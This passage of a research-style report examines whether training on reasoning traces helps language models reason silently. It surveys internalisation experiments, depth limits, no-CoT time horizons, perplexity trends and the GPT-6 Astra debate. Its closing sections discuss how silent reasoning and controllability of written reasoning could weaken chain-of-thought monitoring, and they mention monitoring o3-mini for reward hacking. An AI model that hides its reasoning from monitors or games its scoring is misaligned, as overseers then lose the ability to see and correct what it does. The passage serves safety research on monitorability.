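| Phi-3, 3.8 billion weights | 74% | 28% | 31% | 7% |
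| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 68% | 38% | 51% | 43% |

Answering directly, Mistral scored 51% and GPT-4 scored 44%, though Mistral was trained on 378,000 examples and GPT-4 was given only five. Phi-3 wrote the best traces of the four models but internalised almost none of the reasoning, so a model's skill at written reasoning doesn't predict how much of that reasoning it can learn to do without writing it out.

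The GSM8K traces in the experiment were also short, typically about 20 tokens, while the traces in DeepSeek's collection averaged 5,355. At eight tokens per pass, deleting a DeepSeek trace of average length would take about 670 passes through the data, which nobody has reported doing.

### Where the partial products went

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, repeated the procedure with a network small enough to take apart. It had two layers and learned four-digit multiplication from scratch. With stepwise internalisation it got every test problem right. The same network trained on answers alone got fewer than 1% right, and so did one with 12 layers. (GPT-2 Small's 29% came from a pretrained model and ten times as many examples.)

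Column by column, multiplication works like this. Number the digits from the right, so that 47 has a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4, and 36 has b₀ = 6 and b₁ = 3. The running total for column k adds every product of digits that belongs there, plus the carry from the column before:

t_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + ⌊t_{k−1} / 10⌋

The answer's digit is the last digit of t_k. For 47 × 36:

- t₀ = 7×6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4
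- t₁ = 4×6 + 7×3 + 4 = 49, so write 9 and carry 4
- t₂ = 4×3 + 4 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1
- t₃ = 1, which completes 1692

With four-digit numbers the middle columns are the hard ones. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten different products.

In the network that succeeded, each first-layer attention head (a unit that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from) processed one pair of digits at a time. The network stored information about that pair's product at the position it was processing, often a later digit of the question. To produce a digit of the answer, second-layer heads retrieved information from the positions that held the products for that column. A simple probe could also read the running total t_k far more accurately from this network than from the one trained on answers alone.

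The failed network learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, and then stopped improving. Bai and colleagues fixed this without any traces by adding a second loss that trained the network to represent t_k at each step, and the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. Two layers were therefore enough, but ordinary training on answers had not found the right weights. The written steps helped guide training, and the network could work without them afterwards.

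This study comes closer than any of the earlier ones to finding absorbed steps inside a network. It has the right comparison, an identical network trained on answers alone, and readable intermediate results. The researchers changed digits in the question and watched which output digits responded, but they did not replace a stored product with a wrong one to see whether the answer changed to match. The network also stored products of single digits, like 7×6, whereas the traces listed whole rows, like 47×6=282. It seems to have learned the task in the traces but rearranged the calculation to fit its two layers.

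*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the claim that multiplication itself needs information from distant digits. It argues that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a single line. When the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, a network that repeats one local operation needs only 321 weights. Language models still face the difficulty because they read their input as a line.

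### Keeping the answers and throwing away the steps

Deleting a trace token by token is slow. An easier approach is to let a model reason at length, keep only its final answers, and train the same model to give those answers directly. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and several methods of reasoning at length. They had no answer key, so they mostly kept answers that each method gave consistently.

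| Task | Direct, before | Slow method | Direct, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Following coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading hint in the question | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two replies is better (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The most striking result is on the judging task, where the retrained model wrote four tokens and agreed with people more often than the slow method did. The slow method used about 2,100 tokens to list criteria, score the replies on each one separately and combine the scores. On the first two tasks, the retrained model still wrote 25 and 50 tokens on average, enough for a step or two, so those gains may come partly from written steps.

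The transfer failed completely on GSM8K. The tasks that transferred mostly required the model to read the question properly, ignore a distraction or weigh several things at once. In school mathematics, the model needs one result before it can get the next. But the training data was also poor, with 7,461 questions and only 57% of the target answers correct. Mistral, trained on about fifty times as many examples, reached 38% from answers alone, and gradual deletion added another 13 points. More and better data might have helped this experiment even without gradual deletion.

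### Hiding part of the trace

In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) used a newer way of removing steps. They used two copies of a Qwen3 model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the question and the first part of a correct trace, while the student receives only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Because the teacher continues as if the steps in that first part were already done, the student learns to respond as if it had done them too.

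The researchers hid different amounts of the trace, from none to all of it. The table shows the accuracy of the model with 4 billion weights, with the average number of tokens it wrote in brackets. The student models for mathematics trained on GSM8K, and those for graphs learned to colour ten connected points so that no two neighbours had the same colour.

| Test | Without thinking, before training | All of the trace hidden | 70% hidden | Teacher |
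|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1% (258) | 91.4% (302) | 92.9% (1,124) | 94.2% (2,332) |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9% (5,552) | 17.8% (1,609) | 44.4% (13,146) | 61.1% (18,190) |
| Graphs like those in training | 29.2% (1,576) | 11.5% (67) | 97.5% (3,274) | 91.9% (6,185) |
| Denser graphs that need six colours | 13.7% (1,254) | 10.5% (66) | 79.5% (6,906) | 45.4% (15,489) |

On GSM8K, the student came close to the teacher's accuracy with an eighth of the tokens, but it did not fully internalise the reasoning. It still wrote about 300 tokens, slightly more than before training and enough for a complete worked solution to a school problem. The student had learned to skip the long deliberation that comes before such a solution, while still writing out the solution itself. On the harder AIME problems, hiding the whole trace brought no gain.

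The graph student trained with the whole trace hidden stopped writing its steps but scored worse than before training. The student trained with 70% hidden beat its teacher, even on graphs much harder than those it had practised on, and wrote about half as much. Kalwar and colleagues attribute this result to practice on the student's own responses. But the student trained with nothing hidden had the same kind of practice and scored only 46.7% on the harder graphs, so the hiding must have contributed.

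Ordinary fine-tuning gave the opposite pattern. A student fine-tuned on the graph answers alone coloured 88.7% of new graphs of the practised kind, using 68 tokens. There are over a trillion such graphs, so it can't have stored them. But it coloured only 11.4% of the harder graphs, and on GSM8K it scored zero and rambled until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Its graph answers listed one colour for each point, so the model could choose each colour after reading the earlier ones and may have done some of the work while writing the answer.

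On Countdown puzzles, students trained with 30% to 70% of the trace hidden matched the teacher's accuracy but wrote only a few hundred fewer tokens. On puzzles with five numbers, rather than the three or four used in training, they wrote more than the teacher.

### Shorter traces

Silvestri and Cetin trained models to cope with an interrupted trace. They cut each trace z at a random point to leave a shorter beginning z′, and trained the student to give the answer that the teacher gave after reading all of it. The loss compares the two probability distributions over the answer:

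L = KL( p_teacher(a | q, z) ‖ p_student(a | q, z′) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions match and grows as they move apart.

| Reasoning tokens allowed on GSM8K | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0% | 22.7% |
| 128 | 26.3% | 63.5% |
| 256 | 54.7% | 86.3% |
| 8,192 | 94.5% | 93.6% |

After training, the model needs far less of its trace, but with almost none it does little better than before training. With 32 tokens of trace, the gain was larger on Countdown, from 11.7% to 27.2%, but only for a model trained on Countdown. A model trained on GSM8K scored 12.6% on the same test. So most of what carries over between tasks seems to be an ability to draw a conclusion from a partial trace.

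Training on GSM8K raised the model's MATH score from 45.4% to 58.8% with a 512-token limit, but lowered it from 91.4% to 86.2% with the full token allowance.

Another option is to shorten the traces before training the student on them. Griot and colleagues had two other models each rewrite the traces, which reduced them to between 9% and 21% of their original length on average. Students trained on the rewritten traces wrote 3 to 19 times less, but the original traces gave the highest accuracy in all 14 comparisons. A 9-billion-weight Qwen student scored 86.6% with the originals and 83.4% or 81.7% with the two rewritten sets. A 20-billion-weight student scored 81.5% with the originals and 76.9% or 75.4% with the rewritten sets.

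The researchers also cut the original traces off at the same length as the shorter rewritten ones. Cutting was usually no better than rewriting and sometimes much worse, so rewriting keeps useful steps that cutting loses. The answer-only student that scored 55% did badly partly because it had not learned when to stop, and it ran on to the token limit for 99.9% of questions.

A shorter trace is weak evidence that a student model is reasoning silently. Long traces contain repeated checks and abandoned attempts, and the student can drop many of them without doing the same work internally.

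### How many steps fit in one pass

Some steps are easier to drop than others because information in a transformer only moves up through the layers, even when a later token reads what the network computed for earlier ones. Longer text alone therefore adds working space, as the traces from the wrong maze may have done, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps that each depend on the last. To extend that chain, the network has to write a token and read it back in at the first layer.

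The longest possible chain, or serial depth, is therefore roughly

serial depth ≈ number of layers × number of tokens written

A 60-layer model runs 60 layers in series to produce one token, and up to about 60,000 to write 1,000 tokens. Real reasoning uses far fewer, because many tokens pass no result to later ones.

GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, could internalise a 246-token trace because multiplication doesn't need 246 sequential steps. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers involves 81 single-digit products, none of which depends on another. The trace is long because a model can only write one token at a time. The model also runs a new forward pass for each of the 17 or 18 digits in the answer, which helps with carrying.

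Other problems have no such shortcut. One example is tracking the orientation of a twelve-sided die as someone turns it many times. The die can sit in 60 different orientations, and the order of the turns affects the result. The problem is easy if the model writes down the orientation after each turn. Otherwise, the model has to work through the whole sequence inside its layers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out much of the theory behind this limit, including in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of rounds of computation before it answers, however long the question is. Some problems need more rounds as they get longer. Under a standard assumption about the limits of shallow circuits, any such transformer therefore has a length beyond which it can't solve them all directly,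 whatever its training. Writing intermediate tokens removes this limit. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result, a transformer that can write a number of tokens polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square, can solve exactly the problems in P, the class an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

That result concerns the hardest cases, and a model might still get most questions right. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore studied average accuracy in *Ceiling of a Task*. For the die problem, they show that a transformer running a fixed number of passes does no better than guessing once the sequence is long enough. They point out that this applies to models trained to internalise their traces, since they also answer without writing one. The result also limits how far developers can compress a trace. They can trim it to the steps that build on earlier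 ones, but on a problem like this any further cut lowers accuracy.

The experiments used small transformers trained from scratch. A four-layer model that wrote its steps solved sequences of up to 128 turns perfectly. When the researchers replaced its finished trace with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. They also trained models without traces, using the correct orientation after every turn as a training target.

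| Layers | Turns the model could follow without writing |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

The models followed several turns per layer. A network can do this by combining neighbouring turns in pairs, all at once, and then combining the pairs. It might therefore replace more written steps than it has layers, at least when the steps can be combined in this way.

Trained models often fall short of the theoretical limit. For a different set of 60 operations, a shallow circuit exists that gives the right answer for sequences of any length, yet models trained without traces got only a quarter of long sequences right. Bai and colleagues' two-layer network failed in the same way until they added a second loss to guide its training. The theory also guarantees only that a limit exists, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular question is too long for a particular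 large model.

### Two facts that never meet

A model can fail at a chain of reasoning much shorter than its depth allows. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on facts about invented people, such as who a person's spouse is and which city that spouse was born in. The models learned the separate facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to name the city where the person's spouse was born without writing any steps, they did no better than chance if the two facts came from separate training documents.

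The models could combine two facts without writing out the steps when both facts appeared in the same document, or when one was invented and the other was a real fact learned in pretraining. So learning two facts did not guarantee that the models would combine them silently, even though they were able to do so in some cases.

This fits Boshi Wang and colleagues' explanation that the second fact may be stored only in layers the network has already passed. A fact seen in many contexts may be available in more places in the network. If procedures behave like facts, a model that has learned every step of a trace separately may still be unable to chain the steps without writing them out. Stepwise internalisation avoids this problem by training the model on whole problems while gradually removing the written steps.

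### More depth without more words

Developers can also change the network to give it more serial depth without written steps. In a model with recurrent depth, the same block of layers runs several times before the network produces a token. If a 60-layer model runs its middle 40 layers ten times, each forward pass has 10 + 400 + 10 = 420 layers in series, with no extra weights. Repetition should also help with the problem of the two facts, because a fact stored in the block is available again on the next round.

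The other approach keeps the loop of ordinary text generation but leaves out the text. Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the network's final activations back in as the next input in place of a token, so there are no written steps to read. Ten rounds of this in a 60-layer model give about 600 layers in series before the answer begins. Each vector of activations contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it could hold several partial results or keep more than one option open, whereas a token records one choice from the vocabulary.

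Training a model to use such vectors is harder than training it to write traces, because nobody knows what the right vector for a given step looks like. Coconut gets its training signal from the final answer. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a signal for each step, which makes training more stable. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' multiplication network failed when trained on answers alone but succeeded once training included a target for each running total.

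Both designs raise the limit without removing it. He and colleagues show that a fixed number of repeated blocks or vectors allows only a fixed number of rounds, so a long enough sequence of turns will exceed the limit. Going further requires the number of silent rounds to grow with the problem, as the length of a written trace does.

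## How much current models reason without writing, and why

Theory gives an upper limit on how many dependent steps a model can run without writing, but tests are needed to find out how much of that capacity current models use. The usual measure is the no-CoT (no chain of thought) time horizon. A model with a three-minute horizon gets about half of the questions that take a person three minutes right when it has to answer immediately.

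### How researchers estimate the horizon

Researchers collect questions and find out how long each one takes a person. They make the model answer without writing any reasoning, for example by starting its reply with "Answer:". Then they fit a curve for the chance of success on a question that takes a person t minutes:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The horizon is h, since p is one half when t = h. β sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. With h = 3 and β = 1, a model would get 75% of one-minute questions right and 20% of twelve-minute ones. The method comes from METR, an AI evaluation organization, which first used it on software tasks with no limit on how much models could write.

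Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested how well models solve school mathematics without writing out their reasoning. He used 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from the American contest MATHCOUNTS and Hungarian competitions, and had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long each would take a typical AIME qualifier. When the same model had to answer immediately, with the problem stated five times, it solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes, which puts its horizon on this kind of mathematics at about 3.5 minutes.

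One of those problems is to count the ways police could handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus solved it but got a shorter problem wrong, which was to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight).

Greenblatt used obscure problems because well-known ones had leaked into training data. On MATH and past AIME papers, Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% of problems correctly without writing anything, and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. A model that works out its answers should do worse on harder problems, so this suggests memorization. On the obscure problems, the success rate fell smoothly as difficulty increased.

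### Room to compute without writing

Greenblatt also found that adding irrelevant text to the prompt can help. When he followed each problem with the numbers from 1 to 300, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots gave 50%, and dummy Latin text gave 51%. Stating the problem five times also gave 51%. Filler tokens add no serial depth, but they give the network extra working space. Greenblatt estimates that the benefit is about 0.4 doublings of the horizon, which makes the horizon roughly 1.3 times as long.

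He ran the same test on randomly generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, where a model can't have memorized the answers.

| Model | Problem stated once | Stated ten times | Followed by counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
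| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |

The weaker models did not benefit from the extra positions, so a network apparently has to learn to use them. Gemini 3 Pro gained 15 points when the filler was repetition and lost 21 when it was counting, so the content of the filler matters, at least for some models. Greenblatt found the earliest measurable benefit in Claude 3 Opus and notes that nobody noticed the ability until long after it appeared.

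### The trend since 2019

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, June 2026) extended the test to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks. The questions covered mathematics, code, general knowledge, the use of software tools and safety-related subjects. The human times assume the person has a calculator, pencil and paper. Where no timings existed, the team ran small trials or had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate them.

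GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days).

The team also used a second measure that doesn't rely on human times. They had OpenAI's o3-mini attempt each question eight times with written reasoning and recorded the token count of its shortest successful attempt. GPT-5.5, answering at once, got half of the questions right when o3-mini had needed about 1,500 tokens. This horizon doubled every 437 days. Traces contain restatements and checks, and a stronger model may know a shorter way, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 runs 1,500 tokens' worth of steps inside its layers.

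The human times are the weakest part of the study. When the team used only questions with measured times, the estimated doubling time hardly changed, at 349 days, but the interval widened to between 166 and 1,883 days. In the main analysis, a single benchmark supplied every question that takes a person more than half an hour. Some questions also test recall of facts. However, the doubling time stayed roughly the same when the team dropped any one model or added longer tasks, and it ranged only from 246 to 387 days between subjects.

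Ward, Gould and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, partly because a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering may do badly when it can't. Their trend line reaches about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

### Thirty minutes for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a safety report, or system card, that includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI put Astra's no-CoT horizon on mathematics at about 30 minutes. That is ten times the June figure for GPT-5.5 and above the trend line's value for 2030, although the two studies used different questions.

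AISI had little time for testing and warned that leaked test questions may have inflated the estimate. OpenAI does not offer the public a mode in which Astra answers without reasoning, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The comparison also covers only OpenAI's models, not Claude or Gemini.

How much leakage would it take? Suppose a model's true horizon is six minutes, with β = 1, but it has memorized the answers to a share c of the questions, long and short alike. Its success rate becomes

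p(t) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + t/6)

If c is 0.2, the curve crosses 50% at 10 minutes, and if c is 0.4, it crosses at 30. Leakage alone could therefore raise an unremarkable result to AISI's, but only if the model had memorized a large part of the test. This would be visible in the curve, because success on the longest questions would level off near 40% instead of falling towards zero. Greenblatt's experience with MATH and AIME shows that leakage on that scale happens with well-known problems.

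The only other recent estimate comes from a poor source, Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical summary of a forum post written by an AI model. It gives an unreleased OpenAI model a horizon of 25 minutes, with error bars from 15 to 50. Even if that is accurate, a second estimate in the same range doesn't settle the question of leakage, since two models from one company may have trained on much the same data.

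### What OpenAI found about the causes

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect how useful a model's written reasoning is to an observer. It tracks no-CoT ability, which is how well a model solves tasks without written reasoning, and CoT controllability, which is how well a model can shape its written reasoning on instruction while still solving the task. An observer who reads the reasoning may miss anything the model doesn't need to write or is able to leave out.

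Pachocki and colleagues link no-CoT ability and controllability to different causes. No-CoT ability improved as the base model's perplexity fell, and also with some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

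Model-generated data appears on the other side of that division, which matters to anyone who suspects that trace data drives silent reasoning. But the term "model-generated data" is broad. It could mean reasoning traces, rewritten web pages, invented questions and answers, or conversations, and the study's summary does not specify which. The finding is therefore not evidence that training on traces makes models better at answering without them. It doesn't show the opposite either, because a summary of the main effects may leave out small ones.

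The result on reinforcement learning also needs reconciling with earlier work. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found they followed instructions about their written reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models did better, and further reinforcement learning made models do worse. Astra's system card later reported that Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

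Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always push models in the same direction. One guess is that the direction depends on what the training rewards. A model trained on tasks full of detailed instructions might be more likely to learn to apply instructions to its reasoning than one trained only on contest mathematics. Another guess is that model-generated data could have a similar effect, if developers had a model write traces to a specification, such as staying in one language, and trained the next model on them.

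### Perplexity and silent ability

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If L is the average loss per token, then

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Researchers often report L itself and call it log-perplexity or loss.

Lower perplexity should go with more silent reasoning, because the network predicts each token in one forward pass and ordinary text leaves out a lot of working. If a web page contains "47 × 36 = 1692" with no working, the model can predict 1692 well only by remembering it or computing it silently. The same applies to a program followed by its output, or to a proof that skips three lines. Pretraining on such text directly trains p(a | q, ∅), the probability of the answer with no trace, whereas a trace spells out the missing steps.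 But a model can also lower its perplexity by learning more facts or better grammar, so the link has to be shown by experiment.

OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 base models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out text from its codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. On the fitted lines, log-perplexity fell more in the first nine months after the break (about 0.12) than in the three years before it (about 0.07).

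The ratio depends on the fit, and METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change was less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

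Oddly, two broader measures of capability, METR's own index and one from the research group Epoch, continued along their earlier trends without a break. In a research note that Techkoll describes, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest an explanation. A model can get better at predicting each token or at using many tokens to reach an answer. Perplexity measures only the first, while the capability indexes measure both because they don't limit how much a model writes.

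Kaplan also observes that Anthropic's models gained a lot of capability from large-scale reinforcement learning with almost no change in loss. Together, these accounts suggest that much of the progress of 2024 and 2025 came from better use of written reasoning, and that the base models began to improve quickly again in 2026.

That would fit the no-CoT results. METR found that the time horizon for software tasks doubled every 182 days with written reasoning, about twice as fast as the no-CoT horizon that Ward, Gould and colleagues measured. They say the two diverged after GPT-4 because most gains since then came from written reasoning. If base models did start improving faster in early 2026, their ability without written reasoning should have jumped soon afterwards, and AISI's figure for Astra is at least in the right direction.

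The forum writer draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that efforts to lower base-model perplexity also make models harder to monitor, because lower perplexity reliably comes with more work done without written reasoning. The writer urges every leading developer to publish the relationship between the two, as OpenAI has done.

The correlation is plausible, but it doesn't identify a cause. Newer models differ from older ones in size, data, architecture and later training, and any two quantities that improve over time will correlate. Comparing models from the same period with different perplexities would be a better test. According to Barlark, the post includes such a check on 25 models with published weights.

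People also disagree about why OpenAI's loss fell so fast. Another forum writer, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have considered a mundane explanation first. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it trained around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog of ordinary improvements and some unused computing power could produce a sharp bend in the curve. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but if it's right, the bend can be explained without a new kind of training data.

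### The argument over Astra's depth

Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, in which some layers run more than once before each token. Sites like Slashdot spread the story (*OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). Safety researchers were already noticing that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026), and many people connected this to the reported recurrent depth.

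Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he didn't want confused reporting to set off a race toward models that can't be monitored. The one technical fact he gave was that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 also quotes this in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*.

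That's not much looping by the standards of recurrent depth, since running 40 of a model's 60 layers ten times would multiply its depth by seven. A factor of two also can't explain the longer trend. If the no-CoT horizon doubles every year, it grew about eightfold in the three years after GPT-4, so most of that growth must have come from better use of the layers.

Doubling a model's depth can still matter. In He and colleagues' experiments with the turning die, increasing the number of layers from four to eight more than tripled the number of turns a model could follow without writing. Those turns were easy to combine in pairs, so other problems might benefit less. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Astra's immediate predecessor. If OpenAI's models in between were shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be more than twice as deep as that predecessor.

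The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter traces, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and needs to write out less of its reasoning. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, uses 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, and nobody takes this as evidence of hidden reasoning in Sol. Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, similarly attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture.

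Raschka's argument explains short traces well, but trace length doesn't measure the no-CoT horizon. A model that makes fewer false starts could write less and still need its remaining steps to answer. AISI's test removed written reasoning altogether, so fewer false starts can't explain the score.

OpenAI's own study found that certain architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, but it is unclear how much they contributed to Astra. One way to find out is to fit a line relating perplexity to no-CoT ability using only earlier models, then see where Astra falls. In Barlark's account of draganover's post, Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above such a line on one benchmark, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra is about 8 above on another. OpenAI's published line includes Astra, which would pull the line towards Astra and make the model look ordinary.

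If those second-hand figures are correct, lower perplexity doesn't explain all of Astra's ability to reason without writing. The rest could come from looping, leaked questions, or a change in the training data, and the gap above the fitted line doesn't show which.

### Where trace data fits

The timing is evidence against trace data being a strong direct cause of better silent reasoning. Training on long traces spread from late 2024 onwards, but the no-CoT horizon then fell further behind the written one. If this training greatly improved silent reasoning, the gap should have started to narrow.

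Greenblatt's arithmetic scores also support this. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1, but not GPT-4.1, to reason at length in writing. Yet without written reasoning, and with the problem stated once, GPT-5.1 scored 15.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 15.8%. Qwen3, whose developers trained it on synthetic reasoning data, scored 16.2%. Claude Opus 4.5, which also reasons in writing, scored three times as high. This isn't a controlled comparison, since nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models trained on, and arithmetic is only one skill. But the scores do show that a model can become much better at written reasoning without improving at arithmetic done without writing.

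Traces could still matter indirectly, by lowering perplexity. A larger model, more text or a better training algorithm would lower it, and traces in the pretraining data might too. OpenAI measures perplexity on code, and a model that has read millions of explanations of how programs work may well predict code better. The link between perplexity and the ability to reason without writing would then include the effect of traces without showing it separately. The gains Wang and colleagues got from adding synthetic thoughts to web documents don't settle this, because most of their tests allowed written steps.

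Traces could also raise no-CoT scores without improving reasoning. Almost every trace ends in an answer, and many trace collections draw on the same contests as the test questions. A student model trained on a problem's trace may recall the answer when it has to respond at once. Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that reworded duplicates would remain even if developers removed exact copies. AISI's caveat about Astra could partly concern trace data.

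On the evidence so far, better pretraining is the best-supported candidate for the main cause of the long rise in models' ability to reason without writing. It has a plausible mechanism, and OpenAI found the link in its own models. Architecture and leakage could plausibly each explain part of Astra's jump, but how much is unknown. The case for reinforcement learning is weaker, because it hardly changes loss and OpenAI's study links it to controllability. The effect of trace data is harder to judge, because none of these studies compared the no-CoT horizons of otherwise identical models trained with and without traces.

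### Training runs that would isolate the effect

The experiment would start from a base model that had seen as few reasoning traces as possible. The version of Olmo 3 from before mid-training is a good candidate. Researchers would make several copies and continue training each with the same settings, changing only the added data.

| Copy | Added training data |
|---|---|
| Control | More ordinary text |
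| Answers only | Problems with their final answers |
| Traces | The same problems with traces and answers |
| Mismatched traces | The same problems and answers, with traces from other problems |

The answers-only copy is essential because the copy trained on traces could beat the control just from practice at the problems. If it didn't also beat the answers-only copy, the written steps would have added nothing to the model's ability to answer without writing. The mismatched traces would show whether any extra benefit depends on the steps matching the problem.

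Traces are much longer than answers, so the copies can't be trained on both the same number of problems and the same number of tokens. Researchers would have to run the comparison twice, once with the number of problems equal and once with the number of tokens equal. They would also need several random seeds and more than one model size, since the smallest models may gain little from traces, as Ren and colleagues found.

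Before the test, every copy should get the same short practice at answering immediately. Otherwise the copy trained on traces might do badly just because it had learned to always write out its reasoning first. Every copy should answer the same questions, and these should be written after all the training data. Greenblatt could detect a difference of six points with 907 problems because he compared each model with itself on the same problems.

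If the horizons are h₁ with traces and h₀ without, the effect in doublings is

log₂(h₁ / h₀)

Suppose the answers-only copy had a horizon of 2.0 minutes and the copy trained on traces had one of 2.2 minutes. The difference would be 0.14 doublings, or about 51 days of progress at the rate in the June study, which would make traces a minor cause. They would be a major cause if the difference were a full doubling.

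The researchers should also measure each copy's perplexity on ordinary text without traces. They could then use control models of several sizes to estimate the horizon to expect at a given perplexity. If the horizon of the copy trained on traces matched that estimate, the traces would have worked by making it a better base model overall. A longer horizon would be evidence that learning to write the steps had also taught it to do some of them silently.

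## Whether trace training makes model thinking harder to read

Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways for people to find out why it does what it does. If training on traces makes models better at answering without writing, those people may lose some of what they now read. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers will train models on more and more reasoning traces.
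2. Training on traces lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing.
3. The reasoning a model can do silently will come to include the reasoning that overseers need to see.
4. No other evidence will replace what they can no longer read.

Trace training could also make a model's thinking harder to read even if the model does no silent reasoning. It could teach the model to control what it writes, or pass on traits that nobody can find in the training traces.

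### Why overseers read written reasoning

Researchers began using written reasoning as a safety tool soon after the first reasoning models appeared. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3-mini during coding tasks and look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, even though GPT-4o is a weaker model than o3-mini.

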